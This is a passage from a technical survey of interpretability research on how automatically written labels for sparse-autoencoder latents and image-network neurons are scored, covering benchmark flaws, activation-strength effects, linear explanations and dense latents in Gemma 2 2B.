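McCann compares features with each other instead. In a set of 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand, McCann found only 235 different labels. Of these features, 82.1% shared a label with at least one other, and "plural nouns" alone covered 101. On average, knowing the label narrows the 722 candidates to the equivalent of about seven. The researchers' notes record some of what the short labels omit. One "plural nouns" feature fires in algebra, another in scientific writing, and another in several languages. For 39 of the 70 features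 with a note, the note contains a hedge such as "mostly" or "except".

McCann thinks machine-written labels would overlap at least as much. But nearly all of the most common labels in this set concern grammatical number or gender, so the features probably come from a few narrow tasks, and labels for a whole dictionary may overlap less. Features in different layers may also respond to the same thing, so a shared label isn't always a mistake.

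Still, an ordinary detection test cannot tell whether "plural nouns" is a full description of a feature or only the part that it has in common with a hundred others. McCann proposes a discrimination score to fill the gap. It takes the features that fire on the most similar texts and computes, for each such neighbour,

$$\Pr\left[\,J(t^+) > J(t^-)\,\right]$$

where $J$ is the scorer's estimate, given the label, that the feature fires on a text. The text $t^+$ activates the feature but not its neighbour, and $t^-$ activates the neighbour but not the feature. A label that fits both equally well gets about 0.5, however well it does in detection. McCann puts the cost at roughly 32 times that of a detection score and has not yet tried it with a language model as the scorer.

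### Scoring well without reading the label

A test's design can also give away the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, searched 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 latents of GPT-2 small, looking for rules that would pass them without using the label or the text. In an activating excerpt, Neuronpedia's code marks for the scorer every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's highest. In a non-activating excerpt, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number with any activation in the activating excerpts, rounded up. More tokens have some activation than reach the 30% threshold, so non-activating excerpts have more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in activating excerpts.

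A rule that answers "no" whenever an excerpt has exactly this fixed number of marks outperforms the language models. Chen measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on activating excerpts and the accuracy on non-activating excerpts. In OpenAI's simulation data, an excerpt's position can reveal the answer instead, because the files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first.

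| Test | Rule that ignores the label | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 500 latents | Count the marks, knowing the fixed number | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, same runs | Count the marks, without knowing it | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, marks made alike in both groups | Count the marks, knowing the fixed number | 0.499 | 0.860 |
| Simulation, 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL | Predict 1 on the first five excerpts, 0 elsewhere | 0.227 | 0.160 |

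The third row suggests that the scorer did not rely on marks in the excerpts that revealed the answers. When Chen rebuilt the excerpts to remove this clue, the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. GPT-4 had no such clue in the last row, since it never saw the order of the files. Chen also used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, to predict activations on new excerpts for 49 latents. The correlation was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the predictions did depend on the labels.

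These results make the level of a score hard to interpret. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is less convincing evidence for a label because counting marks gets 0.97. For the simulation data, Chen calculated that a predictor given only the true average activation of each excerpt would score 0.288, compared with GPT-4's 0.160. A label that identifies the right sort of passage but not the right words could therefore, in principle, beat GPT-4's token-by-token predictions.

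Chen does not conclude that published rankings are wrong. A preregistered test found no sign that the giveaways reorder features, but this is weak reassurance because the test also failed to detect a giveaway that Chen had planted. Chen recommends reporting the best label-free rule next to every score, cutting excerpts at random positions, marking both groups of excerpts the same way, and reporting how much of a simulation score comes from differences within excerpts.

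### Good scores for random latents

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an SAE must learn anything in particular to get a high score. They trained SAEs with one part held at or near its random starting values. They picked 200 latents from each and used GPT-4o-mini to write the labels and to score them by detection against random text. Their headline result was an accuracy of 0.87 for the random baseline and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

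The baseline that came this close was only partly random, so its result counts less against the labels than it seems to. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which let it turn by up to 37 degrees, and the encoder trained freely. A label describes when a latent fires, and the encoder determines that, so a random encoder is the fairer comparison. Korznikov and colleagues tried that too, and only about 30% of those latents scored above 0.7. A high score is therefore decent evidence that a latent fires on a describable group of texts, but poor evidence that the model uses its direction.

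*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of a standard set of SAE tests called SAEBench, supports this reading. On the benchmark's test of descriptions, an SAE for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.790. When Chanin gave it random weights and adjusted its thresholds so that as many latents fired as before, it scored 0.694. When he instead shuffled the trained SAE's decoder, so that every latent fired on the same texts but pushed the model in another latent's direction, the score was still 0.790.

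That last result occurs because the test never uses the decoder. A description score depends only on what makes a latent fire, not on how the latent then affects the model's output. The same gap explains the 2023 intervention results, in which high-scoring labels were almost useless for finding the neurons that changed GPT-2's answers.

The audit checked some of the other tests against artificial data with known features, but Chanin could not check description scores this way because the data contain no language to describe. The remaining checks measured noise in the scores. Over five runs on one SAE, each with a fresh sample of 1,000 latents, the average score varied by about 0.5%, and two SAEs' scores would need to differ by at least 0.016 for a single comparison to be reliable. Across four SAEs of deliberately different designs, the spread in scores was only 1.8 times the fluctuation between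 checkpoints of the same SAE. Chanin says that at this ratio, picking the best SAE from one checkpoint is roughly a coin flip.

### What this means for comparing formats

If a vague label gets a perfect score on a test, a precise label can at best tie with it, as in the "stop" example without the stray uses of the word. More generally, if two labels give different answers on a share $d$ of the excerpts, their accuracies can differ by at most $d$. With random comparison texts, $d$ is often tiny.

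A comparison of formats would use the same latents throughout, which reduces the noise. With 1,000 latents, Chanin's method gives a smallest reliable difference of about 0.008. By the formula above, a format that removed every over-broad claim without losing any recall would reach that threshold only if the old labels had wrongly covered at least 1.6% of the non-activating excerpts. The label "Years 2000 and 2001" wrongly covers 0.1% of random text. Precision could therefore easily improve across many labels without a reliable difference in the scores.

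A tie on random text is therefore little evidence against a richer format. The excerpts worth testing are those on which the two descriptions disagree, and a researcher can look for them directly or approximate them with close negatives. Detection and fuzzing use yes-or-no questions, so their scores also don't reflect how well a description captures how strongly a feature fires.

If a richer format outscores one-sentence labels, the gain may come from a better explainer, or from showing its explainer close negatives that the labels' explainer never saw, rather than from the format itself. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from EleutherAI, points out that it is difficult to separate the quality of the latents from the process of writing and grading the explanations.

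### Scores as cheap filters

The best defence of these scores is that they are good enough to throw out bad labels, and that nothing else works at the same scale. Shuffled labels score close to zero in simulation, and random pairings got an F1 of zero in the 2023 audit, so a label unrelated to its feature is unlikely to pass. van der Ben and colleagues call automatic scoring the most scalable approach available, because it can cover millions of features, which interventions currently cannot. They want researchers to keep using it, but more carefully. Chanin likewise keeps the description score among the tests to report by default, while advising against two others in the same benchmark.

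This defence is convincing for a first pass over a catalogue. A filter can let some over-broad labels through if anyone who intends to rely on a feature then runs a stricter, more resource-intensive test, such as close negatives or McCann's discrimination score.

Label scores are a weaker basis for decisions about single features. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same latents repeatedly, using different random draws of excerpts from the same corpus. Detection was the most stable of the four scores they tested, yet its ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Differences between latents that persisted across draws accounted for only 18% of the variation in scores in Pythia-160M and 7% in Apertus-8B, a larger model. Rewording the labels left the detection rankings mostly unchanged.

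These findings are compatible with the small fluctuations that Chanin measured, because an average over 1,000 latents can be steady while individual scores vary a lot. A strict cut-off applied to a single run will discard some good labels and keep some bad ones by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several random draws, the easiest way to find out how much the scores depend on chance.

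## Features that mean different things at different activation strengths

The explainer normally receives only a feature's top-activating examples, so the label describes what the feature does when it activates most strongly. A feature that reaches 8 on those examples may take the value 1 far more often, and on quite different texts.

### Three ways the meaning can change

In the simplest case, the concept stays the same and only its degree changes. A feature for sarcasm might take the value 8 on a savage remark and 1 on a mild one. It might also take a low value on a remark that could be sincere, if the model uses activation strength to represent its confidence that the concept is present. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a study of SAE latents in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, raises this possibility. The word "sarcastic" is enough to describe such a feature because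 sarcasm comes in degrees, but the reader can't tell from it whether a low value means that the sarcasm is mild or that the remark may not be sarcastic.

A concept can also broaden as activation falls. Claude 3 Sonnet has a latent whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones include other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. One sentence can still describe this latent, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge and, more weakly, similar landmarks", as long as the landmarks a reader would consider similar are the ones that weakly activate it. Templeton and colleagues also found a latent for transit infrastructure that fires weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. Few people would predict this from a label about transport, though the connection between tunnels and drilled holes makes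 sense in hindsight.

Finally, a feature can respond strongly to one thing and weakly to something unrelated. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found a neuron like this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. It activates most highly on snow and skiing, and less on dogs. No single concept covers both, so a sentence has to name each one and give its strength, as in "strong on snow and skiing, weak on dogs". That description is short, and the main obstacle to producing it is the usual instruction to the explainer, which asks for one pattern and forbids lists. Even without that instruction, an explainer would struggle to fit five unrelated concepts at five strengths into one sentence.

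### A worked example

Suppose that, among 100,000 tokens, a feature takes the value 8 on 50 tokens that involve concept A, 1 on 950 tokens that involve an unrelated concept B, and 0 on all the others. Every top-activating example shows A, so the explainer writes a label that names only A. A scorer that applies this label perfectly predicts 1 on the 50 tokens and 0 elsewhere. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{0.004 - 0.0005 \times 0.0135}{\sqrt{0.00049975 \times 0.0413}} \approx 0.88$$

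Here 0.004 is the average product of predicted and real activation, 0.0005 and 0.0135 are the two averages, and the numbers under the root are the two variances.

Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times, 950 times at strength 1 and 50 times at strength 8, and its label describes only the strong firings. The label misses 95% of the firings and 70% of the total activation (950 of 1,350 units). It still scores well, whereas very few of GPT-2 XL's neurons had labels that scored even 0.8. The score is high because correlation depends on squared activations, and the 50 strong firings contribute 50 × 64 = 3,200 to the sum of squares, while the 950 weak ones contribute only 950.

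Adding B to the label can lower the score:

| Label | Prediction on A | Prediction on B | Correlation | Firings covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 10 | 0 | 0.88 | 5% |
| "A or B" | 10 | 10 | 0.66 | 100% |
| "A and, more weakly, B", if the scorer takes this to mean half as strong | 10 | 5 | 0.80 | 100% |
| "A, and B at one-eighth of the strength" | 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |

When a feature activates strongly on concept A and weakly on concept B, a label that names both without giving their strengths does much worse than one that names only A. Adding that the feature responds "more weakly" to B helps only if the scorer predicts that B's activation is less than about 35% of A's. A complete description needs to give the relative strength as a number, which labels rarely do.

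Detection can reverse the ranking. If the test draws its active excerpts at random from all the feature's firings, about 5% of them involve A. The label "A" then has a recall of 0.05 and an AUC of about 0.53, while "A or B" scores 1.00 on both. If the test uses only the strongest firings, the two labels tie at 1.00. The scorer doesn't have to say which excerpts activate the feature more in either version.

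Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, criticise the usual tests because they don't check whether an explanation can distinguish high activation from low.

### What SAE latents do below their top examples

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied SAE latents in a one-layer language model. One latent fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 98% of the tokens on which the latent's activation is above 5, but only 25% of those on which it is barely active. Since Arabic script accounts for just 0.13% of the training tokens, 25% is still about 190 times what chance would produce. A weak activation therefore makes Arabic script much more likely, though most weak activations occur on other text.

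To see how general this is, Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from all of them. They sampled the whole range because many neurons seem to respond to one thing in their top examples but respond to several at lower activations. One member of the team scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. A latent's stronger intervals agreed better with its overall interpretation than its weaker ones did.

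Bricken and colleagues point out that a latent may behave inconsistently at low activation because its direction is slightly wrong. Suppose A and B correspond to perpendicular directions in the model's state, and the latent's encoder direction points about 7 degrees away from A, towards B. If we ignore the encoder's offset, a text that contains B will activate the latent roughly one-eighth (tan 7°) as strongly as an equally clear case of A. This is the same pattern as in the worked example. If a slightly wrong direction is the cause, the best remedy is a better SAE, because a label that mentions B would accurately describe a mistake in the dictionary.

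Templeton and colleagues repeated the exercise on Claude 3 Sonnet with concepts that are harder to identify than an alphabet. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four latents, from 0 for text unrelated to the interpretation to 3 for text that matches it cleanly. The strongest activations all matched well, and the ratings fell as activation weakened. The team had picked these latents because they were easy to interpret, so the results are weak evidence about typical ones. The ratings also can't distinguish between the possible causes of the decline that the team lists, which include a concept that broadens as activation weakens, interference from other features and an interpretation that was slightly wrong from the start.

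EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* tested how interpretability varies with activation strength, without using labels. The team gave a language model four excerpts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the one that doesn't. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. All four activating excerpts came from the same tenth of the latent's activations, ranked by strength. Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top tenth than in the bottom one, where it was still well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, it was above 75% in every tenth. The latents came from SmolLM2 135M, a very small model.

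The team then changed the test so that all five excerpts activated the latent and the intruder came from a different decile. When four excerpts came from the top decile and one from the bottom, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. When the four were weak and the intruder was strong, it succeeded about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI concluded that most of these latents can't be on/off signals for one concept, because then the deciles would look alike. The team also found no clear evidence of latents that measure the degree of a single concept. For those, the test should have been equally hard in both directions.

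The asymmetry probably arises because strong examples resemble one another and weak ones vary. A weak example stands out among strong ones, but a strong example among weak ones may look like the most typical of the group. This result would occur whether a latent responds at low activation to a broader version of the same concept or to an unrelated one, and an average over many latents can't distinguish the two cases.

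Deciles can also group a feature's rare strongest firings with weaker ones. The feature in the worked example fires 1,000 times, so its top decile contains 100 firings, 50 on A and 50 on B. The other nine deciles contain only B. The equal intervals of activation strength that Bricken and colleagues used would separate A from B, although they give a handful of strong firings as much weight as hundreds of weak ones.

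*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the intruder test to a model of protein structure, ran six trials in each decile of activation strength that contained examples but reported only each latent's average. A latent that is clear at high activations and obscure at lower ones could therefore get the same average as one that is moderately clear throughout. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses SAE latents to find patterns in collections of data, leaves out activation strength by default, on the grounds that it is "not a well-understood or highly interpretable quantitative property".

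### A separate formula for each range

Researchers who study image networks have gone further in describing weak activations, partly because they have pictures in which people have outlined and named every object. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) introduced a method that treats a neuron as on when its activation is above a threshold, which usually keeps only the top 0.5% of activations. The method then searches for a logical formula, such as "cat OR dog", that covers the parts of the images where the neuron is on.

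La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended this to the whole range. They sort a neuron's non-zero activations into five clusters by size and find a separate formula of three concepts for each cluster. The formula for a given range is the one with the highest intersection over union,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap S(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup S(x)|}$$

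where $M(x)$ is the part of image $x$ on which the activation falls within the range, and $S(x)$ is the part that fits the formula. The search would normally be five times as long as before. La Rosa and colleagues avoid this by estimating the best score each formula could reach and checking only the promising ones, which cuts the average number of formulas they score from 39,656 to 129.

The table gives results for neurons in the last layer of ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. The right-hand column comes from a separate experiment in which La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one range and counted how often the network's answer changed.

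| Range | Average IoU | Neurons with a "default" formula | Answers changed by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| Second | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| Third | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| Strongest | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The weakest activation range has the highest score and the least informative formulas. Most are combinations of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few recur across neurons. La Rosa and colleagues call them default labels because the method also produces them for every range of an untrained network. Weak activations and common colours both cover much of each image, so they overlap whether or not the neuron has learned anything.

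Above the weakest ranges, the formulas usually describe something definite. Many neurons become more specific as activation rises or, equivalently, broader as it falls. Neuron 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly particular settings. Neuron 368 instead responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and judged that about 85% respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* had reported 31% for the highest activations alone. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that their judgement is subjective, and default labels may inflate the count, since a mixture of colours has little to do with any object. A single sentence may well be enough for the remaining 15% or so, which responded to related concepts at every strength.

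### Descriptions as weighted sums

Oikarinen and Weng object that five formulas with three concepts each give a reader 15 concepts to keep track of, and that the concepts interact in complicated ways. They propose a single formula for the whole range, which they call a linear explanation. It predicts a neuron's activation on an image $x$ as

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{u} w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $c_1$ to $c_u$ are concepts, $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in the image, and $w_i$ is a weight. In the worked example, the linear explanation would be "8 × A + 1 × B", which predicts every activation exactly. The explanation of the snow-and-dogs neuron begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". For another neuron, three older methods gave the labels "lobster", "hand" and "human hands". Its linear explanation is "2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind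 instrument + 0.47", where the last number is a constant.

Fitting an explanation starts with a table of which concepts are present in which images. Oikarinen and Weng filled in this table in two ways, once with human labels and once with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image. They converted SigLIP's scores into probabilities with

$$P(c \mid x) = \sigma\big(a \, E_T(c) \cdot E_I(x) + ab\big)$$

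where $E_T(c)$ and $E_I(x)$ are the lists of numbers that SigLIP computes for the concept and the image, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They chose $a$ and $b$ so that the probabilities agreed with human labels on a large set of photographs. With SigLIP, the candidates were about 8,400 words and phrases.

The next step finds a first set of weights for neuron $k$ by minimising

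$$\lVert w^\top P - q_k^\top \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\left(\tfrac{1-\eta}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2 + \eta \lVert w \rVert_1\right)$$

Here $P$ is the table, $q_k$ is the list of the neuron's real activations, and $\eta$ is 0.99. The first term measures the error over all the images in the fitting set, including those on which the neuron barely activates. The second penalises large weights and drives most of them to zero, but it still leaves too many concepts for a person to read. A greedy search therefore builds the final list one concept at a time. At each step it tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and keeps the one that most improves the correlation on a separate set of images. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if the best addition raises the correlation by less than 0.02. The method then recalculates the weights for the chosen concepts without the penalty.

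Oikarinen and Weng tested the result by adapting OpenAI's simulation score to images. A different and more powerful SigLIP model estimates the probability of each concept in new images, and the formula turns these probabilities into predicted activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The test used 10,000 images for ResNet-50. A one-concept label counts as a sum with a single term. The table compares linear explanations with CLIP-Dissect, the best of the three older methods in the test, on neurons near the end of five image networks.

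| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, human labels | Linear, SigLIP | Average number of concepts (SigLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 1.5 |

The SigLIP explanations have some advantage because a related model scores them. When Oikarinen and Weng used a model from another family as the scorer, the ResNet-50 result fell from 0.38 to 0.30, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.17 in the same test.

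The explanations in the last two rows average fewer than two concepts, which makes them barely longer than an ordinary label, yet they score two to four times as high. Length is therefore probably not the main reason for the improvement. Fitting the whole range of activations seems to matter at least as much as adding concepts. Part of the gain may also come from choosing concepts by their correlation, which the test also measures. The comparison doesn't include the same concepts without their weights, so it can't show how much the weights contribute.

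The explanations are still weak in absolute terms. In ablation scoring on ResNet-50, they scored 0.07 and the older methods scored at most 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average. Oikarinen and Weng attribute much of this to neurons that have no simple explanation, and suggest applying the method to SAE latents, which it could handle without changes.

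The formula is not specific to images. For text, a language model could estimate the probability that each concept is present at a given token. But labelling in language models still mostly focuses on strong activations. Even PRISM, which writes several descriptions per feature, samples and clusters only high activations. Zhang and Wang also made their complaint about scoring two years after linear explanations appeared.

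### Whether weak activations matter

One defence of ordinary labels is that weak activations are mostly noise and hardly affect the model's output. Bricken and colleagues argue that large activations are the most important ones to interpret correctly, because they change the model's predictions more. This follows almost directly from the design of a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output scores is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. They concede that the argument isn't conclusive for larger models. Templeton and colleagues don't expect very weak activations to mean much either. They found that setting them to zero can make a latent more specific without adding much to the SAE's reconstruction error.

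The argument is sound for one activation at a time, but weak activations can have a larger total effect than strong ones because there are so many more of them. If effect is proportional to activation, B accounts for 70% of the feature's total effect in the worked example. Like correlation, reconstruction error is a poor guide here because it squares the activations. Deleting every firing on B would remove 70% of the total activation but only 23% of the sum of squares.

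Oikarinen and Weng measured the effect directly. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss (a measure of error) on each image. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and calculated

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \in \text{top } \beta} |I_k(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I_k(x)|}$$

where $I_k(x)$ is the average of neuron $k$'s effects on accuracy and on loss for image $x$, and $\beta$ is the share of images included, starting with the strongest activations.

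| Share of images, strongest first | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last block of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10% | 14% |
| 10% | 31% | 39% |
| 50% | 77% | 85% |

These figures support both sides of the argument. An image in the top 0.2% contributes about eight times as much to the neuron's effect on the output as the average image does, as Bricken and colleagues would expect. But together the images in that group account for only 1.5% of the effect. One older labelling method uses just the 15 strongest images, the 0.03% in the first row, so its labels describe only about 0.25% of the effect.

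However, this measurement adds up the sizes of the effects and ignores whether each one helped or harmed the network, so random jitter that slightly improves half of the answers and worsens the other half would count as a large effect. The figures show that weak activations change the output, but they don't show that the changes follow a pattern anyone could describe.

La Rosa and colleagues found that masking the third or fourth range changed the network's answers almost as often as masking the strongest, and that nearly all the neurons had definite formulas in those ranges. The middle activations are therefore hard to dismiss as noise. Masking the weakest range had less effect, changing 9.7% of answers compared with 11.6% to 13.8% for the other ranges, and its formulas were mostly the default ones, which describe nothing definite. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of the weaker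 ranges relative to the strongest, since each weaker range covers more of the image.

All of these measurements come from neurons in image networks, and SAE latents may be different. A latent is exactly zero on most tokens, so it has fewer opportunities to produce weak effects. Arabic script accounts for 81% of the Arabic latent's firings, and for even more of its total activation, because the stray firings tend to be weak. When Bricken and colleagues removed this latent from the model's computation, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text both where the latent had been highly active and where it had been about half as active. "Arabic script" is a good label for this latent despite the 25% figure at the lowest activations.

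A researcher could find out whether a latent's weak activations need their own description by setting only those activations to zero and checking whether the model's predictions change. This is a stricter test than reconstruction error. If the predictions stay the same, a label for the strong activations is enough.

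## Features that are active on a large share of all text

The Arabic-script latent stays at zero on nearly all text, so its label only has to describe a rare event. Other latents fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers usually call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and dense latents are among the hardest to label.

### Why density makes labelling harder

If an on/off feature fires on a share $p$ of tokens, a reader without a label has $H(p)$ bits of uncertainty about whether it fires on a given token, where $H$ is the same function as in the earlier counting argument. This is about 0.97 bits for a dense feature that fires on 40% of tokens and about 0.011 bits for a rare one that fires on 0.1%. A reader who always guesses "off" is wrong 40% of the time about the dense feature but only 0.1% of the time about the rare one, so a label for the dense feature has far more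 errors to remove.

In the counting argument, there were at most $2^{266}$ labels of up to 20 words. The possible firing patterns outnumber these labels after about 280 tokens for the dense feature, and after about 24,000 for the rare one. As before, this proves nothing about any real feature. For example, a feature that fires on every second token has the maximum uncertainty of one bit per token, but the label "every second token" describes it exactly.

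Density also weakens the explainer's evidence. The dense feature fires 400,000 times in a million tokens, so the peaks in 20 top-activating examples make up 0.005% of its firings. For the rare feature, they would make up 2%. The dense feature fires on about 13 tokens in a typical 32-token excerpt. The excerpts might come from a recipe, a court ruling and a football report, so they look like ordinary text to the explainer.

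Detection also requires excerpts on which the feature never fires. If a feature fired on 40% of tokens, independently at each token, fewer than one 32-token excerpt in 12 million would contain no firings. Real features often fire in long runs, so such excerpts do exist, but they are unusual texts and a poor sample of the contexts in which the feature is inactive.

Label scores fall as density rises. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this in 2025 in SAEs at every level of sparsity they tried. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, reports only a slight decline. But the team trained those SAEs with a penalty against dense latents, so the result mostly concerns latents that fire on less than 10% of tokens.

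An average score over a whole dictionary can hide the problem. Suppose 100 of an SAE's 16,384 latents each fire on 40% of tokens, and 160 latents are active on a typical token. The dense latents make up 0.6% of the dictionary but a quarter of the latents active on that token. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent's score by how often it fires.

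### Whether dense latents are artefacts of training

Researchers often assumed that dense latents were noise, which would not need describing. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took an SAE for that layer and deleted from the model's states the subspace that its dense latents span, meaning all the directions those latents can produce in combination. They then trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they trained another SAE after deleting the subspace spanned by the same number of non-dense latents.

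Almost no dense latents appeared in the first case, while the control still had many. The result was the same with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't get rid of dense latents, since their number leveled off within about 100,000 steps.

The experiment is good evidence that the model's states contain something that an SAE can only reproduce with latents that fire often, but it doesn't show that each dense latent has a meaning. The number of dense latents also depends on the SAE's settings. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), SAEs for GPT-2 small began to fill up with dense latents when 256 latents could be active at once, and had many more at 512. The model's states have only 768 numbers, so an SAE that can use this many latents at once can do nearly as well by learning the few hundred directions along which the states vary most. The resulting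 features seemed noticeably harder to interpret.

Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. They compared each latent with every other latent in the dictionary by multiplying the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions. A latent's score was its highest product. Two exactly opposite latents score 1, because both similarities are −1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the team found none. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

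The pairs occur because a latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives that, if the penalty on activity is small, the best SAE uses one latent for a variable that is active less than half the time and two opposite latents for one that is active more often.

A catalogue with one label per latent therefore describes a single quantity in two places, with each label covering only half of it. One remedy is to let activations be negative, so that one latent can represent two opposite concepts. *AbsTopK* (2025) introduces an SAE design that does this and reports better reconstruction and more interpretable latents. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the same design reconstructed the states of Pythia-160M worse than an ordinary SAE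 did. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also successfully merges opposite pairs in tests on artificial data. With any of these designs, one sentence has to describe both ends of the scale.

Individual dense latents are also partly arbitrary, which is a more serious difficulty for labels. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. For example, if a model tracks the distance from the start of the sentence and the distance from the start of the paragraph, one SAE might have a latent for each, while another has two latents that each mix them. Both SAEs reconstruct the model's state equally well, and the first is barely sparser because dense latents are so often active together. Each latent in the first SAE has a short description,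 but describing one in the second requires a weighted sum of the two distances.

### What the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B track

Sun and colleagues then looked for quantities that could explain the dense latents in every layer of the model, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents each. They used automatic tests to sort latents into classes. One class contains latents whose meaning seems to depend on context, standing for different concepts in different texts. The other classes relate to position, parts of speech, the next token's first letter, the model's uncertainty and the main direction of variation in the model's states.

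To find latents that track position, the team ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and measured how far the model's state pointed along each latent's decoder direction. They calculated the rank correlation between this value and the number of tokens since the last period, the last newline or the beginning of the text. They counted a latent as a position latent if any of these correlations was above 0.4 or below -0.4. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, and latents that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. The paragraph latent the team examined did not respond to newlines added only for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks.

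The phrase "the number of tokens since the sentence began" defines a quantity briefly and exactly, but how well it describes a particular latent is less certain. A rank correlation of 0.4, the cut-off, accounts for only 16% of the variation in ranks, so a latent just above it depends mostly on other things. The team also measured the direction itself rather than the latent's activation, which is zero below a threshold.

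Parts of speech match dense latents less well. The team ran 10,000 sentences with grammatical tags through the model and tested how well each tag predicted whether a latent fired. Many narrow categories, such as verbs, were poor predictors, but a broad class of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in the early layers.

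An AUC of 0.8 leaves a lot unexplained. If the label correctly classifies 80% of the tokens on which a latent fires and 80% of those on which it doesn't, it makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 tokens. For a latent that fires on 40% of tokens, the label removes about 0.27 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether it fires. "Meaningful words" is therefore a fair summary of such a latent but far from a full description.

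The latents for initial letters are much more clear-cut. Each latent's decoder direction raises the model's scores for some next tokens and lowers them for others. Sun and colleagues listed the 100 tokens that each latent raises most and the 100 that it lowers most, then selected the latents where at least 90% of the tokens in either list began with the same character. In the last layer, 114 latents met this criterion, and 21 of them were dense, making up 20% of that layer's dense latents.

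| Initial letter | Share of tokens on which the latent fires | Share of the 100 most affected tokens with that letter |
|---|---|---|
| T | 16% | 99% |
| R | 16% | 98% |
| D | 14% | 98% |
| M | 15% | 97% |
| C | 14% | 93% |
| U | 11% | 93% |
| I | 13% | 91% |
| S, mainly "Sl" | 0.6% | 95% |
| B, mainly "Br" | 0.6% | 91% |

"Changes the odds that the next token starts with R" is an accurate one-sentence description of what the second latent does. It doesn't specify when the latent fires, and the test didn't measure that.

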